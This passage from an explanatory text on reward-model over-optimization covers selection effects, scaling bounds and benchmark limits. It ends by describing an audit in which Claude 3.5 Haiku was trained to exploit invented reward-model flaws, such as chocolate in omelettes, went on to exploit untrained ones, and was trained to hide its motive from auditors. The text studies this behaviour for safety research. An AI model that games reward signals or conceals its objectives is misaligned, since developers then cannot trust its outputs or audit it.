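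The students prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's output by a score from a program that checked the arithmetic. That remedy requires ground truth, which a developer lacks for a superhuman reward model. The students trained only this very small model on the probe, but larger policies have also learned to exploit their judges, as in the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

### Accuracy under optimization

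The probe scored 98% on solutions that the model wrote before anyone had trained it against the probe. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs has the same limitation, because optimization selects the highest-scoring outputs, including those that score highly by mistake.

Suppose one in 1,000 answers contains a trick that always gets the top score from a reward model, and the model is right about every other answer. In a benchmark of random pairs, only about 0.2% would contain exactly one such answer, so measured accuracy would be at least 99.8%. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will contain the trick 1.6% of the time. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and to more than 99% with 5,000. Training a policy against the reward model can have a similar effect by making the trick more common.

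Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied over-optimization in 2022 by treating the scores of a fixed "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from that point, and later fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes similar declines in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

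How far optimization can safely go depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified case where the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the training data contain at most $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

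$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, optimizing harder can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from about $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$.

The same scaling closely fitted experiments in which reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also held with noisy labels, but the noise was random, unlike a mistake that all labelers share. The result can help a developer decide how much harder to optimize after collecting more data, but it can't show whether the extra optimization improves true quality on a task where nobody can measure that quality.

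Some errors do no harm, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified form of policy-gradient training, the usual way to train a policy against a reward model. In the simplest case, training pushes up an output's log-probability, relative to the other outputs, at a rate equal to

$$\text{current probability} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{average reward}).$$

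Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.16. Training pushes up the mediocre answer at a rate of $0.30 \times 0.34 = 0.102$ and the excellent one at only $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$, so the policy may get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0 avoids this, because the average reward falls to 0.01 and training pushes up only the excellent answer.

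Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect training. But the guarantee holds only if the starting probability of those outputs is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it offers little protection against rare tricks in a long training run. The researchers designed accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak.

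Benchmarks may also test a reward model on the wrong outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies a reward model only to the current policy's outputs, which may differ substantially from a benchmark's. Malik and colleagues found that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a well-trained policy, and they advise developers to adopt the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of simply using the model itself. A developer can also repeat the checks on the policy's latest outputs as training proceeds, as long as the results don't become part of the reward.

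### An audit of a model that exploits reward models

A policy may also exploit flaws that training never rewarded it for exploiting. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment with 52 invented flaws in reward models. One was that they give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described all 52 flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The only link among the 52 behaviors was the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed would score well.

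This is a problem for a developer who fixes flaws one at a time. Penalizing chocolate in omelettes might remove that habit but leave the general tendency in place. A published list of a reward model's flaws could even help a later policy that has learned this tendency, if the list ends up in its training data.

The researchers also trained the model to hide why it behaved this way, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the crucial step was finding the small share of documents that described the flaws. The fourth team, which had no access, failed. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes, using a tool that identifies concepts in the model's activations. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about concerning AI behavior worked just as well for finding those documents.

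An audit of this kind uses different evidence from a test of the model's answers, so the two are more likely to be independent. The experiment also shows how to estimate the share of unsound models that pass a check, which the Bayesian calculation assumed. Researchers can build models they know are unsound and count how many get past the auditors. One of the four teams missed the problem here, which is close to the 30% in the example, but four attempts are far too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

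All four teams also examined the same artificial model, and Anthropic cautions that a real problem may not trace back to a small, revealing part of the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model that other researchers can use to test their methods. More trials on it would give a better estimate of how often auditors miss this particular flaw, but estimating how often they miss unsound models in general would require models with many different flaws, including some the auditors' methods were not designed to find.
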